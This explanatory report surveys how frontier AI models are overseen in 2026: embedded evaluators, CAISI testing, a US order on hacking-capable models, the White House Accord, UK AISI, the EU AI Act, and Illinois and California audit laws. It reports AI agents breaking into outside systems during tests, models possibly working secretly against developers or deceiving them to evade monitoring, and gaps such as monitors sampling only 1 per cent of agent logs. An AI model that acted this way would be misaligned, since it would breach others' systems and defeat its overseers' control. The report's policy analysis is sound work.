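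On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.

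In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The terms of the agreements support his argument. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it needs for an agreed project, whereas METR's team at Anthropic has broad access that doesn't depend on a particular question. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. However, OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it may expand them.

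Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

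Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR has no such powers over Anthropic, which invited it in and decided what it could see. In the hacking example, METR's team might learn the test result within hours and could later tell the public, but it couldn't delay the launch.

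### What the designs take for granted

All of these designs need people who can tell whether a frontier company is safe. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence when it compared five earlier American proposals, from OpenAI, civil society groups, academics, the California legislature and members of Congress. Four of the five assumed that capable outside auditors exist and can get the access they need. Four assumed that governments have enough technical talent for tasks such as setting standards, and four assumed that developers can turn general guidance into practice.

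The supply of auditors is a weak point for a market in which several regulators compete. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found obstacles ranging from auditors' lack of independence to poorly defined audit standards. CNBC describes the evaluators on whom Anthropic and OpenAI now rely as a handful of small groups, and METR is working inside both companies. A developer that fell out with one certifier might have trouble finding another qualified one, and a commission would be reluctant to shut down a bad certifier if nobody could replace it.

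Government expertise matters even where private bodies do most of the oversight. Ball's commission has to decide whether a certifier was negligent, which means judging whether a competent one would have caught the problem. General guidance is also hard to put into practice because tests are still unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to generalize test results to other settings.

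The five proposals agreed much less about which techniques reduce the risks. All of them called for safety standards or risk management frameworks, but only two or three held the same view on any specific measure, such as watermarking AI-generated content or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

According to Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, governing frontier AI takes at least three things: standards that define what is safe enough, incentives for companies to meet them, and evidence that they do. Each design is weak in at least one of these:

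- **Regulatory markets and opt-in certification** create incentives and a way to gather evidence, but leave the content of the standards to bodies that don't exist yet. Ball's incentive also depends on how much liability developers face.
- **Auditing** is strongest on evidence. It needs insurers, customers or lawmakers to give companies a reason to accept a demanding audit and act on the results.
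- **RAND's strictest model** includes all three, but Congress would have to pass it, and the technical standards that it would draw on are still to be developed.
- **Belfield's partnership** has a powerful incentive in access to chips. Its evidence would be less convincing if the partners assessed their own models.
- **Embedded evaluators** can supply unusually good evidence. They have no agreed standard to apply, and the company risks little except its reputation if it ignores them.

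Combining designs could fill some of these gaps. For example, an embedded team could collect the evidence, a licensed body could write the standard and a law could set the penalty. Brundage would prefer federal fines for violations, backed by pressure from insurers and customers, so a company that escaped one source of pressure would still face another.

Companies have accepted part of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Such a law would prevent a company from dismissing its only evaluator after an unwelcome report. Someone would still have to decide in advance which findings were serious enough to delay a launch.

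## What do the US government and AI companies do together now?

No US federal law specifies which findings must delay the launch of a frontier model. Instead, the government and the companies cooperate through voluntary arrangements. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a separate review of models' hacking abilities. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on their internal controls.

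### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's work has changed less than its name since it began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump wants the government to call AI "super intelligence".

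In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding, which aren't legally binding. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that they also didn't provide for telling the public about the tests. The agreements covered no other frontier companies.

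CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the developer. The announcement leaves out how long CAISI has with each model and what a developer must do if CAISI finds a problem.

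Developers often give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose a tester asks an ordinary chatbot to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network, and it refuses. The tester has learned that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the program. With the safeguard removed, the tester can find out. The model's ability matters because users regularly find ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the model could remove them. A full assessment needs both versions, one to measure what the model can do and the other to measure how well the safeguards work.

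The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons that isn't available to companies. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not list the models or the results, so the figure shows little beyond CAISI's level of activity and its access to models.

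### A small office without a statute

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts the year's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. By Transformer's figures, UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to put an average of at least $200 million a year into embedded evaluation, more than 13 times Transformer's total for CAISI.

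In July the office's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and iterated amplification, and many people in Washington rated its technical staff among the government's best. But neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on anything these experts find.

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June. An administration created it, so another could close it. That month, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI could use more resources, partly because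 the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The bill would mostly help CAISI continue its current work, with slightly more money and less risk of abolition.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was the lead author of the 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalization and had worked at Anthropic. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI still had no permanent director. It also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

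Critics of the new reporting line fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Published reports would help outsiders judge who is right, but according to Transformer, the administration in June stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

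Some joint work is still made public. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were generally right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67 per cent. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

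Scale kept the test data private so developers couldn't train on it, but it published a description of the test and its results. A government evaluator can also protect its questions without hiding everything else. This is relevant to the review Trump ordered in June, which is much more secretive.

### The classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design a review of the most capable hacking models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with these parts:

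1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets the threshold.
4. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners".
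5. Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. For example, a developer might plan to give a model to several banks on 1 October, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and to everyone else on 20 October. The government could get the model as early as 1 September, but it could also get it later, because 30 days is a maximum.

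The early release makes sense because a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a criminal, and the bank wants to find them first. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of fixes.

The review is entirely voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The order provides no new money. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, the review would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its users.

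Developers may not feel free to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the pre-release reviews and the trusted-partner scheme could become mandatory in practice, though not in law. A hospital might hesitate to buy a model that had skipped the review, and a court might later ask why the developer had skipped it. The firm also points out that the order chose an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial products. The order reduces NIST, CAISI's parent, to one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

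### A framework that stayed secret

A White House official said on 3 August that the government had finalized voluntary AI safety tests, but did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems.

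The next day, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the framework. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* lists what the public would not learn, including the companies covered, the criteria, the trusted partners and the reasons for any decision. It argues that an evaluation is supposed to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret evaluation can't do. People may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or a political grudge if it objects.

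There are strong reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret. Published questions would soon end up in models' training data, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. These reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished and that the White House had not indicated when it might be released. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part, but Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

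By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, had sued for the records (Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages to the group. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, received a copy and wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Three weeks later, the public still had no criteria for trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

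### One official with two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, and objects that this gives no outsider the chance to catch a mistake. The order clearly gives the director the first job but is vaguer about the second. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

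Suppose the classified test has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, but its designers left out attacks on the equipment that controls power stations. A model that is excellent at those attacks but average at everything else scores 50, so the government has no reason to ask for access. The mistake could survive because the people best placed to notice it are the designers who made it.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term contracts. Many of their staff already work on AI and cybersecurity, they have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would examine the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.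 The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money but considers both manageable. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

This would help because a second team might notice the missing power-station tasks. It would do less to reduce political pressure, because the research centres depend on government contracts, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They would be independent of OpenAI but might find it awkward to contradict the NSA. The administration does not appear to have responded publicly to the proposal.

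### Has the testing changed a release?

The number of frontier developers with agreements to let the government test their unreleased models grew from two in August 2024 to five by May 2026. NIST expects the agreements to encourage voluntary improvements to products, but its announcement gives no example of a company that fixed or delayed a model because of something CAISI found.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, since it may have shared its findings privately or classified them. But the public has a record of repairs that followed British tests and no comparable record for American ones.

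The government has held up models by other means, though. In the first half of 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Some of them later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

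These cases make it less clear that reviews are voluntary. A developer can refuse a review without breaking any rule, but it may cooperate only because it knows that the same government has already forced a competitor to withdraw a model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. If officials can restrict a model regardless of its test results, companies also have less reason to put effort into the tests and more reason to lobby.

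### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among them. The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording, which amounts to this:

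1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that models don't break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
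4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The second and fourth layers address a past failure at OpenAI. One of its teams noticed unauthorised activity weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the warning didn't reach people who understood its importance. A team assigned to follow up such signals, and directors who expected to hear about them, might have helped.

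The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company has its monitors read 1 per cent of its agents' activity logs, and they do. The control is operating as intended, but an agent could still misbehave in the other 99 per cent. An auditor could object that the control is inadequate, but without a common standard the company could dismiss that as opinion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so for now they would be writing the standards for their own audits. NPR's report on evaluators adds that outside testers have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts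 of interest.

The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump has called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which may matter given the export controls on Anthropic. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

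Five days after the signing, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the task force was considering whether to require companies to report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. By then, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping to the accord.

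Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies have undertaken to do the following:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways.
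- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for their controls in place. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

None of these commitments is due yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because they already have outside evaluators in their offices, but it is unclear whether METR or Accenture would count as the external auditor.

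Oddly, each company is supposed to have an auditor a month before it has minimum standards, so the first auditors may have nothing definite to audit against. In the meantime, they could comment on the company's draft standards, but only if the company lets them.

The published commitments also don't require anyone to release an auditor's findings. In January, outsiders may be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, and perhaps which one, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor was allowed to see or whether the company fixed the problems the auditor found. Clayton's recommendations are due around 1 February, a day after the last deadline. That timing would let the task force ask the companies for this information before it advises the president on whether voluntary promises are enough.

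## How do the UK, the EU and US states divide the work?

Britain, like the US federal government, relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, but it has a larger testing institute. The EU has written safety duties into law and can fine companies that neglect them. California and Illinois leave most of the checking to private auditors, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire one.

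### Britain's institute has access but no legal powers

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models that companies agree to give it. No British law requires a developer to hand over a model, answer the institute's questions or fix the flaws it finds. The institute has no more legal power than CAISI, but its tests have had more visible results, such as the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding.

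Voluntary access gives companies some influence over what happens after a test. Suppose the institute finds ten vulnerabilities in a model and the developer fixes seven before the launch. The institute can urge the developer to fix the other three, but it can't make the developer delay the launch. It could warn the public, but then the developer might give it less time with the next model or no access at all.

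The UK, the EU and the US also helped found an international network of government AI institutes, which runs joint tests. Joint testing is difficult partly because two laboratories can get different results from the same model even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt will record success about 20 per cent of the time, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will record about 89 per cent. Governments that want to rely on one another's tests therefore have to agree on details such as the number of attempts, as well as on the tasks.

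### A shared fund for alignment research

UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) put the fund at more than £15 million when it opened in July 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from Microsoft, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (Capacity, 2026).

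The official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, lists public funders such as UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart and UK Research and Innovation. Other funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project also offers computing resources that many university researchers couldn't otherwise afford. The first round supported more than 60 projects in eight countries, with an average grant of at most about £450,000.

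Applicants must address one of two questions set by the UK AI Security Institute: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, or how to design systems that don't try. Scalable oversight could contribute to both. A weaker model that reliably detected sabotage in a stronger model's code would help with prevention, while a better form of debate training might produce a model less inclined to cheat.

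OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund, and UK AISI tests OpenAI's models. This is less worrying than Accenture's position at Anthropic, because the grants pay outside researchers, not the people who test the models. Still, if OpenAI withdrew, the institute would have to find several million pounds elsewhere, so a public quarrel with the company could be more costly.

### Europe's law and the code that fills it in

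The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It imposes more on developers whose models could cause harm on a large scale, which the act calls systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the additional duties:

- test the model, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse it
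- assess the risks and reduce them
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattacks.

Developers must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt them from the systemic-risk duties.

A duty to test a model doesn't specify details such as which tests to run and who should run them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other interested groups. Signing is voluntary and doesn't change a developer's legal duties, but it gives the developer a recognised way to show that it is meeting them.

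The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It asks them to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to testing it themselves. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has been through the process, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

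The exception for a failed search could matter a great deal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. If METR and a few similar groups were all busy, a developer that had approached them might be able to launch its model without an outside evaluation and still comply with the code. The exception is reasonable, since qualified evaluators may not be available, but the requirement for outside evaluation will have less effect than it appears to until there are more of them.

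The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The European Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it. This suggests that the companies find the terms tolerable, perhaps because the terms are sensible or because they are lenient.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

Developers have had to follow the rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market before the rules began have a longer transition. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office now has:

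1. It can request information and documents.
2. It can obtain access to a model and evaluate it.
3. It can require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.
5. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model before its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But developers don't need its approval to launch a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and act on it.

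The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these don't resolve its concerns, it can formally request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the relevant part of the act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

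The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests concerned models' security, their monitoring after release and the use of independent outside evaluators. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks. According to Mondaq, the figure of 30 refers to the requests about training data and copyright, though some press reports, including Arab48's, give the impression that the Commission questioned all of these companies about safety.

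After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the Commission became blunter. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible model recall. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the attacks, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

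The European Commission now plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

An investigation would test how far the act applies to a company's internal work. The attacks happened during tests, and the act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Commission succeeded, the EU would have a way to punish failures that OpenAI's proposal for incident reporting might not cover. It would also risk a dispute with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American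 companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has suggested that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she also thinks some of the companies' warnings could be marketing. Enforcing her rule on the basis of companies' own statements would give them a reason to play down their models' dangers, so the Commission would need enough expertise to assess those dangers itself.

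That expertise is limited. Lawfare describes the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission, but it can't replace staff who have time to read thousands of pages of replies.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit.

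The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That total includes later stages of training, which partly answers Ball's objection that computing thresholds can miss models improved after their initial training. The audit requirement applies to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million.

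From January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The framework must also explain how the developer manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

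The developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied. The auditor needs demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety, but doesn't need a licence. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment terms can't depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define this phrase, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic.

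Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published with redactions. But the developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could also make it very hard to compare, say, the records of 40 hacking tests with months of internal messages.

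The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive information, so officials may never see the complete findings.

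The act requires the developer to set and explain its thresholds, but lets it choose the numbers. Its framework could restrict only models that broke into all ten of the simulated company networks in the earlier example. If the developer then launched a model that broke into nine, the auditor would have no violation to report.

The state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A company that expected to earn more than the penalty from an early launch might decide to pay it, although the publicity could hurt the company more.

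The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face met neither description. The developer would still have to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

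### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 lets California recognise especially qualified auditors, and AB 1405 sets basic rules for all AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 began much closer to Ball's proposal for opt-in certification. Under the March 2025 draft, a developer whose model had a certificate from an approved private body would have had civil immunity for harm the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers first replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove in court. Later drafts dropped the presumption and proposed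 a state commission on AI standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a draft that would have covered audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with the law. The final act also omits the commission and the advanced standard.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". It must consider their technical expertise, risk assessment methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in the criteria for its auditors. The agency will write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for problems such as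 conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This is fairer to victims than immunity would have been, but it gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit, which the immunity was meant to encourage.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with California law, and isn't limited to frontier models. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without joining a public register. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

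- They can't audit a company if they have a financial, business or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They can't audit systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- They can't assign someone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept a job with the company until they have finished.

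The rule on business relationships is clearer than Illinois's ban on financial interests, and would give the state stronger grounds to question an auditor in Accenture's position. Earlier drafts barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them apply for a job there the next day. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

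An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer it to the attorney general. AB 1405 doesn't penalise a company that gets a bad audit. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the act doesn't require the auditor or the company to publish it or show it to the state. The report must describe what the auditor couldn't examine, which would be useful to outsiders if they could read it.

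Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will have one, but won't require developers to hire from it. A developer could hire a verification organisation recognised in California for its Illinois audit, but the first Illinois audits may begin before California has recognised any.

### Access, publication and the power to stop a release

| Arrangement | Can the checker compel access? | Who publishes the findings? | Can anyone outside the company stop a release? |
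|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | The institute or the company, if they choose | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, to documents and models | No general duty to publish the Commission's findings | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, to materials the auditor reasonably needs | The company, with redactions | Not because of a bad audit |
| California | No | Nobody has to | No |

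Suppose again that a developer finds, a week before launch, that its new model can break into nine of ten simulated company networks. UK AISI might have found the same thing if it had been given access to the model, and it could advise the developer to wait. In California, the two new laws would not require the developer to ask an auditor's opinion.

Under the Illinois act, the developer would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the model's launch, so customers might learn the result that day. The auditor might not examine the decision until months later. Illinois does forbid large developers to operate frontier models in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

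Only the Commission could order the developer to keep the model off the market, and its order would apply only in the EU. The Commission would have to learn of the result and assess it within the week. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks, and it was still assessing their answers when Newsit published its report. At that speed, it is more likely to restrict or recall a dangerous model after launch than to prevent the launch.

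## Can an outside body check that a company's oversight works?

The Illinois act sets no maximum failure rate for a developer's oversight of its models, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedure without learning whether the procedure works. A standard that required effective oversight would need a metric that an outsider could measure and a threshold for passing.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

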